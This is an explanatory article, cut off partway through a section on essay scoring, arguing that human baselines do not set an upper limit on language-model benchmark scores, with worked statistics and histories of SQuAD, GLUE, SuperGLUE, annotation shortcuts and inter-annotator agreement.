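# Why human performance does not bound language model performance on benchmarks

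## Human baselines and the idea that they set a limit

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a given text goes on. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models. Researchers compare the models by means of benchmarks: a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a common kind the tasks are questions, and an answer key lists the answers that count as correct, whether or not they are. (People write the keys, and people make mistakes, so a model can lose a point by being right.)

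Benchmark results for models are usually reported with a human baseline, the score that a particular group of people reached on the same benchmark under particular conditions. A model's score of 70% is easier to interpret when readers know that people score 72%. Readers often also treat the baseline as a human ceiling, the highest score a model could reach or even the highest ability it could have. Bowman (2023) rejects this idea in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, which lists as a potentially surprising point that human performance on a task is not an upper bound on a model's performance.

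### Who sits the test, and how

Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, describe how human performance on a benchmark is usually measured. The benchmark's makers recruit several people, often crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs through a website), and give them a random sample of the questions. The human score is either the average of their individual scores or the score of the majority answer to each question. Sometimes the makers add an "expert" score, typically by having members of their own team take the test.

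MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave 20 randomly chosen problems to six university students as a rough human comparison. The students had one hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who dislikes mathematics solved 8, and the others solved 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who solved 18 was a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, who missed problems only because of small arithmetic errors. Hendrycks and colleagues add that expert performance is "theoretically 100% given enough time".

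This one small exercise yields 40%, 72% (the average of the six), 90% and 100%, and someone could report any of these as "human performance on MATH". The choice hardly mattered when the best model scored 6.9%, but it matters now that *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) can describe MATH as largely solved. A model that scores 93% has beaten a gold medallist who had an hour and no calculator, but the same medallist might score higher than the model with an afternoon and a calculator.

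Crowdworker baselines also partly measure effort, which pay can affect. RACE is a reading test that Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren aged 12 to 18. Crowdworkers earned 70 cents or a dollar per passage to answer five questions and label the kind of reasoning each one needed. They got 73.3% right. Lai and colleagues doubted that all of them had read the long high-school passages carefully. Storks and colleagues point out that crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly, so they may reason less than they would in ordinary life.

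Some newer baselines are far more careful. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark that tests decisions about whether to comply with a norm, deviate from it or escalate the matter, recruited only people with work experience and had seven of them judge each of 1,200 scenarios. It included dummy scenarios to catch anyone who was not reading, and gave people the same instructions as the models.

Small samples make human baselines noisy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns of this and asks developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the testers recruited them. The number of questions also matters. If people get a share p of n questions right, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 85% on 100 questions this is about 3.6 percentage points, so the usual 95% margin is about 7 points either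 way, which is larger than the gap in many comparisons between models and people.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing a system with a large, representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. These adults would do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The system's result would be a percentile, the share of these people it outscores. But they concede that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human capability. For example, a representative sample of a thousand adults will most likely include no olympiad medallist.

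### What "human level" can refer to

"Human performance" has at least five possible reference points: a typical person, a specialist, the best person alive, the pooled answers of a group, and a perfect score. The literature on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, has not settled on one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median person and states that current models are already superhuman in many respects. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". The Levels of AGI scale, as restated in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), places systems at the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of skilled adults and reserves "superhuman" for a system that outperforms everyone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses "superhuman" for any score above average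 human accuracy, so a system can qualify while scoring below nearly half the people who take the test.

IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, but systems in language research are usually compared with a loosely estimated "human baseline", as Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) write in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that the people behind these baselines are often graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers, chosen because they were easy to recruit. They also object that a single average hides how widely people differ.

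The pooled group is the least familiar of the five, and a little arithmetic shows why it deserves its own place. Suppose five people answer yes/no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
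- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.328

If five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, their majority vote is correct about 94.2% of the time, even though none of them has learned anything. A system that scores 90% would therefore outscore each person but not the majority vote. As more voters are added, the majority's score approaches 100%, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and the errors stay independent.

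People's errors are seldom independent, so a majority vote cancels the mistakes they make separately but not the ones they share. Each question in the *SWAG* benchmark (2018) gives the start of a scene and four possible endings, and the test-taker picks the most likely one. On 100 of these questions, a single crowdworker scored 82.8%, and a majority vote of five workers scored 88%. If their errors were independent, the five should have scored at least 96%. They must have tended to miss the same questions, either because those questions were hard for everyone or because the answer key was doubtful.

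*SWAG* also tested an expert, the paper's first author, who scored 85.0%. About two months later, the language model in *BERT* (2018) scored 86.3%, which was higher than the single worker and the expert but not the five workers. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) reports that BERT outperformed individual expert annotators, which is accurate, though there was only one expert and the margin was 1.3 points. Given the noise in a 100-question baseline, it is not clear that BERT differed from any of the three human scores. *SWAG* had sensibly concluded that if five untrained workers can outscore the expert, the real upper bound is probably higher than either score.

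### Time, money and number of attempts

Even with a fixed reference point, "superhuman" leaves details such as speed and cost unspecified. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, although both would get the same mark for correctness. Similarly, a system may match a specialist for a few cents or for more than the specialist would charge.

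Human and model scores can also reflect different amounts of effort. A developer can run a model once per question, or run it a thousand times and submit the most frequent answer, which is again a majority vote, but over one model's answers. The people in a baseline normally get one attempt. Tools raise a similar difficulty. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with whatever tools it comes with, but they acknowledge that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

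A system's price matters to someone deciding whether to buy it, but it is nearly irrelevant to whether human performance sets a ceiling. One answer that no person could reach would refute the ceiling, even if producing it were ruinously expensive.

### Two claims that go by the same name

The idea that human performance sets a limit has two versions. One is that no person or system can score higher on a benchmark than its human score. The other is that a system trained on human text cannot become more capable than humans. People conflate the two claims, but each requires different evidence.

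The claim about tests looks plausible because people write the questions and the answer key. If the makers of a test cannot score above 90% on it, people naturally suspect that the last 10% is faulty. Benchmark makers have often worked as if the claim were true. *Human vs. Muppet* estimates human scores to see how much "headroom" models have left. *SuperGLUE* (2019) went further by excluding candidate tasks on which a model already beat crowdworkers or came close.

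RACE has a figure called "ceiling human performance", 94.5%, which comes from a check of the questions. Lai and colleagues went through a sample by hand and found that 94.5% of the questions were unambiguous and had a correct answer. Storks and colleagues cite the figure as an expert score to compare with the crowdworkers' score, but nobody scored 94.5%. As a limit on the test, it is slightly too low. The faulty questions also have entries in the answer key, and guessing among four options would match about a quarter of them, for a total near 96%. The figure also has little to do with the 73.3% that people scored. Declerck and colleagues report that by 2023 the best system was almost 20 points above the human baseline on RACE, which is still below the "ceiling".

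If a benchmark's answer key is correct and the human baseline is below 100%, the baseline is not a limit, because anyone who knows more of the answers can score higher. The idea that human baselines set a limit is more plausible when the key consists of human judgements with no independent fact to check them against. If two judges of a translation often disagree, no system can agree with both of them all the time, and the rate at which people agree with one another starts to look like a limit.

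Saturation is a different kind of limit, reached when the best systems score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. They left human baselines out of their definition, partly because models that have all reached the human score may still differ measurably. A high score is poor evidence of ability if it results from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

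The claim that human ability limits model ability starts from how models learn. The main phase of training adjusts a model to give a higher probability to the word that came next in a piece of human writing. A perfect predictor of human writing would presumably write as people do, errors included. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that a model trained to imitate worked examples perfectly will match whoever produced them but not surpass them. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a statistical version of the argument: as models grow, they approach one fixed distribution, that of human text, and only a limited number of abilities help predict it.

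Neither work concludes that today's models are limited to human performance, and both cite reinforcement learning as a reason. This kind of training rewards a model for good results without anyone showing it how to get them. Bowman gives the same reason and compares the method to the one that produced superhuman play at the board game Go. Bowman's other reason also applies to imitation, because a model trains on far more text than any person could read and may combine knowledge that no one person has. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) says people are often confused about how a mere mimic could outperform the expert it learned from, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes three ways this can happen.

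Whether a model counts as superhuman depends largely on which of the five reference points it is compared with. A model that knew everything specialists have written down, and nothing else, would have a wider range of knowledge than any living person, but some person would have known each of those things first. It would be superhuman compared with the best individual but not with humanity's pooled knowledge.

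A model's scores can therefore disprove the claim about tests many times without disproving the claim about ability. A system no better than a competent specialist in each subject will outscore crowdworkers on many benchmarks. To challenge the second claim, a test needs to compare the model with the best people, or use answers that don't depend on human opinion, such as the result of a game, an experiment or a proof.

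## GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD: passing the score of paid crowdworkers

Between 2018 and 2021, language models passed the published human scores on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, three widely used tests of reading and inference in English. Crowdworkers paid between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour supplied most of those human scores. The results led to headlines about machines that read better than people, and then a long argument about what the scores measured.

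### How models passed the human scores

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, consists of Wikipedia paragraphs and questions that crowdworkers wrote about them. Each answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph, which the test-taker has to find. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as falling under gravity, and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". When Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the test in *SQuAD*, their best program scored 51.0 and people scored 86.8. The researchers expected the remaining gap to be harder to close.

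Those two figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit. Suppose the key is "movement of the monsoon trough" and someone answers "monsoon trough". SQuAD's scoring ignores "the", which leaves four words in the key and two in the answer. Both words of the answer are in the key, so precision is 1, and they cover half of the key, so recall is 0.5. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. Exact match, the stricter measure, gives this answer no credit. Rajpurkar and colleagues, who took this example from their human data, found that people lost points mostly over where a phrase should begin or end.

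Models first passed the human score on SQuAD in exact match. In January 2018 Microsoft's system scored 82.650 and Alibaba's 82.44, against a human score of 82.304, which Fortune covered in *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The SQuAD test set has roughly 10,000 questions, so each of these scores has a standard error of about 0.4 points, more than either system's lead. People were still ahead on F1. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a system passed the human F1 score of 91.22 in September 2018, and by 2020 the best system had reached 95.38, a lead of about four points that sampling noise can't explain.

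By then SQuAD had a harder version, SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the paragraph, so a system also has to abstain when there is no answer. *Know What You Don’t Know* (2018), which introduced it, reports an F1 of 66.3 for a leading model and 89.5 for people, a gap of 23 points. The same kind of model had trailed people by only 5.4 points on the old version. A system closed the new gap in ten months, by March 2019. In June 2021, the top entry on the public SQuAD leaderboard had an F1 of 93.2 and an exact-match score of 90.9, compared with 89.5 and 86.8 for people.

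Models passed the human score on GLUE even faster. GLUE is a set of nine tasks on single sentences and pairs of sentences, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing. It had no human score for the whole set until May 2019, when *Human vs. Muppet*, by Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman, reported 87.1. The best model at the time scored 83.9. By early July, about six weeks later, a model had scored 88.4.

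The GLUE team and several colleagues had already prepared a successor, SuperGLUE, with eight harder tasks. In one of them, COPA, the test-taker reads a sentence such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and picks the likelier cause, either "The sun was rising" or "The grass was cut." In another, Word in Context, the test-taker decides whether a word has the same meaning in two phrases. For example, "board" has different meanings in "room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows." People averaged 89.8 over the eight tasks, and the best baseline model averaged 71.5. The *SuperGLUE* paper predicted that the gaps would be challenging to close.

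The human score on SuperGLUE, 89.8, went unbeaten for about twenty months. The first two systems to pass it were Google's T5 + Meena and Microsoft's DeBERTa, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. Google's system reached 90.2 on January 5, 2021, and Microsoft's reached 90.3 a day later, as Endicott reported in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. Microsoft's 90.3 came from an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9, according to Microsoft. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022) reports that a system called Vega v2 led the table in October 2022 with 91.3.

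### Where the human scores came from

SQuAD has several published human scores. The 2016 SQuAD paper reports a human F1 of 86.8 on the test set and 90.5 on the development set, which developers use to tune models. The leaderboard for the next version listed 91.2. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, measured human performance on SQuAD with its own method and reported 80.7. The strongest published model at the time scored 77.8, which was about 3 to 13 points below human performance, depending on the measurement.

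Declerck and colleagues conclude that the scoring method in the original SQuAD paper also probably underestimates people. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each question from different workers, then treated the second as the human answer and scored it against the others. A model could earn full marks by matching any of these answers, while the human answer had one fewer to match. SQuAD 2.0 used a more generous method, collecting an average of 4.8 answers per question and taking the majority answer as the human one.

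For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman sampled up to 500 test items per task, had five crowdworkers label each item, and took the majority label. The workers first saw brief instructions and practised on 20 examples. Anyone who got fewer than 65% of those right could not continue, though the platform could not fully stop people from changing their answers after looking at the key. Pay averaged $17 an hour on the main task. Nangia and Bowman call the result a conservative estimate, and one of the nine tasks shows how conservative. On the grammar task their crowdworkers scored 66.4, where five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. (The scale is a correlation with the key, multiplied by 100.)

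One GLUE task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. People got an F1 of 59.5 after seeing 20 labelled pairs, while BERT got 72.1 after training on 364,000. Nangia and Bowman could not work out from the data what rule the original labellers had followed, so they could not explain it to their workers. When they retrained BERT on 1,000 pairs, it scored 55.8, below people, and with 5,000 it scored 61.0, slightly above. Most of BERT's lead on this task therefore seems to come from learning how this dataset was labelled, which people could presumably also learn from a few thousand examples.

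SuperGLUE's human average of 89.8 combines baselines from several research teams. The table shows six of SuperGLUE's eight scored tasks, with figures that Declerck and colleagues compiled. The system column gives the best score on each task among the five highest-ranked systems of early 2023.

| Task | People | Best system | Test items people answered | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 |
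| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100 of 500 | $23.75 |
| MultiRC (marking each proposed answer true or false) | 81.8 | 89.6 | all 166 questions | not stated |
| ReCoRD (filling in a missing name in a news story) | 91.7 | 96.4 | all 10,000 | $3.60 |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 | $17.00 |
| Word in Context | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 of 1,400 | not stated |

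The systems answered every item, while people did so on only a few tasks. The "all" for MultiRC is doubtful, because *SuperGLUE* notes that its human score comes from an earlier, smaller release of the test.

The human samples are so small that leads by either systems or people are uncertain. The human score of 89.0 on 100 BoolQ items has a standard error of about 3 points, so the systems' lead of 3.4 could easily be chance. On COPA, people scored 100%, but a group that got 3% of such items wrong would still have about a 5% chance of answering all 100 correctly, so people may not be ahead of a system at 99.4. Sampling error on BoolQ and Word in Context alone gives the human average across the eight tasks a standard error of about half a point. DeBERTa's lead in January 2021 was 0.1 points for the single model and 0.5 for the ensemble, too small to conclude with confidence that it passed people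 that month.

The tasks also differ in how they combine people's answers. On RTE, five workers voted on each item. On Word in Context, four people each labelled 100 items, and the reported 80.0 is the average of their individual scores, which ranged from 79 to 82. The overall human score of 89.8 therefore combines the results of group votes on some tasks with the average individual's score on another.

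Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some human scores, particularly on ReCoRD. This is plausible, but they report no experiment showing that better pay raises scores on the same items, and workers on the best-paid tasks also had more training. Their evidence on Word in Context is firmer. At a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022, they asked 25 participants to answer six items from the test. The majority agreed with the answer key on three of the six. For instance, 18 people thought "picture" had the same meaning in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself or his world", but the key lists the meanings as different. Overall, 52% of votes matched the key, about the same as random guessing.

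Declerck and colleagues list at least three of those six items elsewhere as problem cases, so the experiment cannot show how common such items are. It does suggest why neither people nor systems scored much above 80. The answer key follows the sense divisions of dictionaries and similar resources, and lexicographers disagree about where one sense ends and the next begins.

### Shortcuts

A system can also do well on a test without the skill the test is meant to measure, by using a shortcut, which is a pattern in the test items that reveals the answer without that skill. One image classifier learned to identify skin cancer partly by detecting rulers, because doctors' photographs of malignant growths were more likely to include one.

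Researchers found many shortcuts in natural language inference, the category of task that includes RTE. The test-taker reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows. Many versions have three labels: the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Nobody should be able to do this without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, hid the premise and trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on about 67% of items in SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, and about 53% in MultiNLI, one of GLUE's nine tasks. Always giving the most common label would have scored roughly a third on either.

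The clues came from the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. Many added a negative word when asked for a sentence that contradicts the premise, so a "not" or "nobody" made the label easier to guess. Declerck and colleagues found a similar regularity in CommitmentBank, one of the SuperGLUE tasks. If the hypothesis appears word for word in the premise, the label is usually "true", but if it follows "I don't think" or a similar phrase, the label is usually "false". They argue that the second pattern confuses people, since a claim isn't false just because the speaker doesn't think it's true. The best systems score 98.6 on this task, and people score 95.8.

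Hiding the premises can prove that a shortcut exists, but not that a given model takes it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models take the shortcut of treating shared words as a sign that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Its test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and the hypothesis follows in half of them. In one pair where it does not, the premise is "The judge was thanked by the clerk" and the hypothesis is "The judge thanked the clerk". A model that goes by shared words will get the first half right and the second half wrong. BERT, after training on MultiNLI, did roughly that. On the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow, it scored far below the 50% that guessing would give, although its ordinary MultiNLI score was not far from that of people.

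The equivalent study on SQuAD came before any model had outscored people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but was about something else, so the correct answer did not change. For the precipitation question, it might have been "Magnetism causes sediment to rise." The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75 to 36. The added sentences made the test somewhat harder for people too, but their F1 fell only from 92.6 to 79.5, about a third of the models' drop.

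Overlap between training and test questions is also a problem. Declerck and colleagues cite a study of BART, another language model, on a set of factual questions called WebQuestions. BART correctly answered 76% of the questions that had appeared in its training data, but fewer than 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared.

One of Declerck and colleagues' arguments about shortcuts is weaker. Nangia and Bowman had also scored BERT on only the GLUE items where all five workers agreed, which should be the clearest. On some tasks BERT did worse on these items than on the full test, and Declerck and colleagues suggest that it had learned quirks of the data. The largest such drop, from 65.1 to 59.3, is on a pronoun task. But 65.1 is the score for always giving the most common label, so the drop may only mean that this label is less common among the clear items. On most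 of the other tasks BERT did better on the clear items, but people improved more, and their lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2.

### Higher scores and better reading

Despite these caveats, a human baseline is not the highest possible score. SQuAD 2.0 is the clearest example of the three. Its human score came from a majority answer and its test set is large, yet systems beat that score by about four points on both measures. This holds whether the extra points came from better reading, from learning how crowdworkers trim their phrases, or from a shortcut. Shortcuts may even let a model outscore a perfect reader. For example, one MultiRC item marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. The two answers mean the same thing, so no amount of careful reading would lead a person to both labels.

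The claim that models read better than people depends on a benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. In April 2024 the journal Nature ran a headline that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, including reading comprehension. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024) that the makers of a benchmark name it after what they hope it tests. A system can therefore outscore people on a "reading comprehension" benchmark without being better at reading comprehension.

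Mitchell gives four reasons. The test questions may have been in the training data, the training data may have contained items so similar that the model could reuse their patterns, or the model may be using shortcuts. The fourth and most general reason is that nobody has shown that a good test score goes with related everyday abilities in models the way it tends to in people. An adult who scores 93 on SQuAD can almost certainly summarise a letter from the bank, but a 2019 system with the same score could only pick out stretches of text.

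The human score of 81.8 on MultiRC reflects the answers of four people, an answer key with some contradictions, and an unknown rate of pay. It does not mean that adults misunderstand nearly a fifth of what they read in a short paragraph. If the score is a poor measure of human reading, then a model passing it is weak evidence about human reading, though it may still be evidence about the model.

When Microsoft announced DeBERTa's result, it called it a milestone but wrote that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can use what they know from one task to solve a new one with few or no examples. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that the models of 2023 were superhuman at language. They also find no good evidence for the opposite, since nobody had run the comparison under fair conditions. Their criticism is therefore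 a reason to suspend judgement and does not prove that humans were still ahead.

### What later models did

Several of the specific weaknesses disappeared quickly. The Winograd task in SuperGLUE asks which person or thing a pronoun refers to, and its designers tried to leave no statistical clues. In 2019 BERT scored 64.3 on it, slightly worse than always giving the same answer. The best system in the 2023 table scored 98.6, and people scored 100. The SQuAD 2.0 scores show that models also improved quickly on unanswerable questions.

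SuperGLUE also has a diagnostic set of sentence pairs, written by experts rather than hurried crowdworkers, that tests particular features of language, such as double negatives and words like "only". It does not count towards the average. The best baseline model of 2019 scored 38.0 (again a correlation multiplied by 100), while people scored 76.6. PaLM 540B, a large Google model, later reached 72.9, so most of the gap had closed by 2023.

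Vega v2, which had the highest average, scored −0.4 on this set, about what a system would get by giving every example the same label. It scored 100.0 on a second diagnostic, which tests whether a model treats male and female pronouns alike, but *SuperGLUE* warns that a system can also get this score by always giving the same label. Vega v2's developers may not have worked on the diagnostics because they did not count toward the average. Declerck and colleagues nevertheless include the 100.0 when they count six tasks out of ten on which systems outperform people. Every other system in their table scores below people on the pronoun test, so it would be fairer to leave that test out and count five out of nine.

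Unlike BERT and DeBERTa, ChatGPT was tested without any training on the tasks themselves. It therefore lacked one advantage they had over people, and it had fewer chances to learn the habits of a particular group of crowdworkers. It did badly in early 2023. Declerck and colleagues collected scores of 58.0 on COPA, where guessing gives 50, and 64.6 on Word in Context. They set ChatGPT aside because they considered it too far from human level to matter for their argument. Those scores come from one of the first versions of ChatGPT and don't show how well the models of 2026 perform.

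### Reporting a human baseline fairly

Declerck and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers put as much effort into measuring human performance as developers put into their systems. They want the people tested to be well trained and better paid. They also want makers to publish who these people were (including their languages, nationality and expertise), how many of them labelled each item, what guidelines they had, and whether the final figure is an average or a vote. Their most useful proposal may be to release every individual answer. Anyone could then calculate the scores of the best person, the worst person and the majority, and compare a model with people on the same items. With the individual answers for SuperGLUE, a few minutes' calculation could resolve much of the uncertainty about January 2021.

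*STREAM (ChemBio)* turns similar advice into a scored checklist. When the test is whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, a careless human baseline can make the model look more dangerous than it is, because the people tested may do worse than they could. A human score of 89.8 with no further detail would fail, because a developer must also report the size and make-up of the sample, how long people had, and what resources they could use, such as internet access. Full marks also require a margin of error, the time people actually spent on a typical question, how the testers motivated them, and any difference between the human test and the model's, such as a shorter set of questions. All of this has to be in the developer's own report, even if someone else ran the baseline years earlier.

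In the STREAM standard's invented sample answer, fifteen specialists with PhDs work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. Few benchmark makers could afford that for nine or ten tasks. But STREAM lets a developer leave out the human baseline if it would cost too much, or if weaker models have already scored well above human experts on the same test. The developer must then explain the omission and give readers something else to compare the model with.

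## Machine translation: when human text and human judges set the standard

Translations have no answer key like a multiple-choice test's, so researchers assess a machine translation by comparing it with one that a person wrote, or by asking people to rate it. These raters often disagree. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often, or how closely, two people give the same items the same labels. A short calculation shows that it is not the highest score a system can reach, though many researchers have treated it as one.

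### Agreement between people is not a limit

Suppose two annotators answer yes/no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which happens on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions, and when both are wrong, which happens on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, since each question has only one wrong answer. In total they agree on 68%. A system that is always right agrees with an annotator whenever the annotator is right, which is 80% of the time.

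An imperfect system can agree with the annotators more often than they agree with each other. If it is right on a share q of the questions, and its errors are independent of the annotators', it agrees with each of them on a share 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. This exceeds 0.68, the annotators' rate of agreement with each other, when q exceeds 0.8, which means the system is more accurate than they are. Inter-annotator agreement is therefore a baseline here for one typical annotator.

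The same reasoning applies to graded scores, such as marks for essays. Suppose each essay has a true score, and a rater's mark is the true score plus a random error. Let T be the variance of the true scores and V the variance of one rater's marks, which is larger because it includes the errors. Two raters' marks have only the true score in common, so the correlation between them is r = T/V. An ideal scorer always gives the true score, so its correlation with one rater is T/(√T × √V), which equals √r. If two raters correlate at 0.64, an ideal scorer can correlate with either at 0.80.

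These results require that there is a right answer or a true score, and that the raters' errors are independent of each other. For graded scores, the errors must also average out to zero, be unrelated to the true score, and be about equally large for both raters.

The arithmetic changes if people share errors. Suppose the two annotators are still right 80% of the time, but both always get the same tenth of the questions wrong. On the other nine tenths, each is right eight times out of nine, independently. They now agree on 82% of the questions, while a perfect system still agrees with each of them on only 80%. A system that repeats the shared mistakes and makes no others would agree with each annotator on 90%, and so would outscore the perfect system.

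### Evidence from real and simulated annotators

Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), looked for the origin of the belief that agreement between human annotators limits machine performance. They quote six papers that state this belief, some by prominent researchers, but none cites a source, and a professional literature-search service could not find one either. The search did find six papers describing 20 systems that scored above inter-annotator agreement, on tasks such as finding particular terms in clinical notes and detecting deception in real trials. For these systems, the median inter-annotator agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

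The 20 systems are enough to refute a universal claim, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the search discarded papers in which people agreed more than the system did. The comparison is also flawed, because the papers usually measured systems by F1 and people by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For the two annotators who agree on 68% of questions, with "yes" and "no" equally common, kappa is (0.68 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.36. A perfect system would have an F1 of 0.80 against either annotator, so comparing 0.80 with 0.36 makes its lead look far bigger than it is. Boguslav and Cohen point out that the two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when people mark phrases in a long text, but this doesn't apply to yes/no tasks such as detecting deception.

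Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using the same measures for the model's agreement with annotators and the annotators' agreement with each other. They simulated two annotators who label items "yes" or "no". Each item is a number x, and an annotator says "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so labels for items near zero are almost random. They trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator. On 100 new items, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappa values were about 0.35 and 0.16.

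The model won because it always gave the more probable label, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the less probable one. Both simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could equally be one person labelling everything twice. A model can therefore agree with a person more than that person agrees with their own earlier answers.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation less favourable to the model and ran it under 54 combinations of conditions. They varied how consistent the annotators were, how much their thresholds for "yes" differed, whether the model's answers were noisy, and how much the annotators relied on information the model didn't have. The model fell short of inter-annotator agreement in 8 of the 54. In all eight it lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven its answers were also noisy. Disagreement between a strict and a lenient annotator helped the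 model, because it learned a threshold between theirs and so agreed with each more than they agreed with each other.

The belief that models can't outperform people may have seemed right for so long because older language systems missed much of what people take from a text, and so usually did fall short. Richie and colleagues recount that the belief also led one team to collect a new set of word-similarity ratings, SimLex-999, because models had reached the supposed ceiling on the older sets. Those sets could have remained useful for longer.

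Agreement between annotators can help show that a model is better than they are, even when nobody knows the right answers. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) start from the fact that two people agree at least as often as they are both right. If one person being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, two people with accuracy p are both right at least p² of the time. Their accuracy is therefore at most the square root of their agreement rate. For the annotators who agree on 68% of questions, this limit is 82.5%, close to their true accuracy of 80%.

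Xu and colleagues use the model's agreement with the combined human label, such as a majority vote, as a lower bound on the model's accuracy. This bound holds if, wherever the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as that same wrong answer. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

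On SNLI, the set of sentence pairs from the previous section, they estimated that annotators were at most 87.9% accurate and the model SemBERT at least 91.9%. With 10,000 test items, they were more than 99.9% confident that SemBERT was ahead. On a smaller test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, the best model was also ahead, 97.1% to 93.9%, but with only 62% confidence. With five grades of sentiment instead of two, the best model's lower bound was 59.1% and the human upper bound was 66.0%, so the bounds don't show which was more accurate.

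The SNLI result holds only if SemBERT did not learn the annotators' shared mistakes. Xu and colleagues could check their assumptions only on two tasks with known answers, naming the most frequent colour or shape in a picture. The models there were object detectors trained on generated pictures, so they presumably could not have learned people's errors. SemBERT could have, because SNLI's training data come from crowdworkers, whose writing habits created the shortcuts described earlier. The 91.9% is therefore a more reliable measure of agreement than of accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few reliably correct answers before applying the method.

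### Two ceilings for essay scoring

Automated essay scoring has used agreement between human raters as a reference point for years. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) replaces it with two other figures. For both, Uto assumes that the benchmark scores a model against the average of two raters' marks, which contains less error than either rater's marks.

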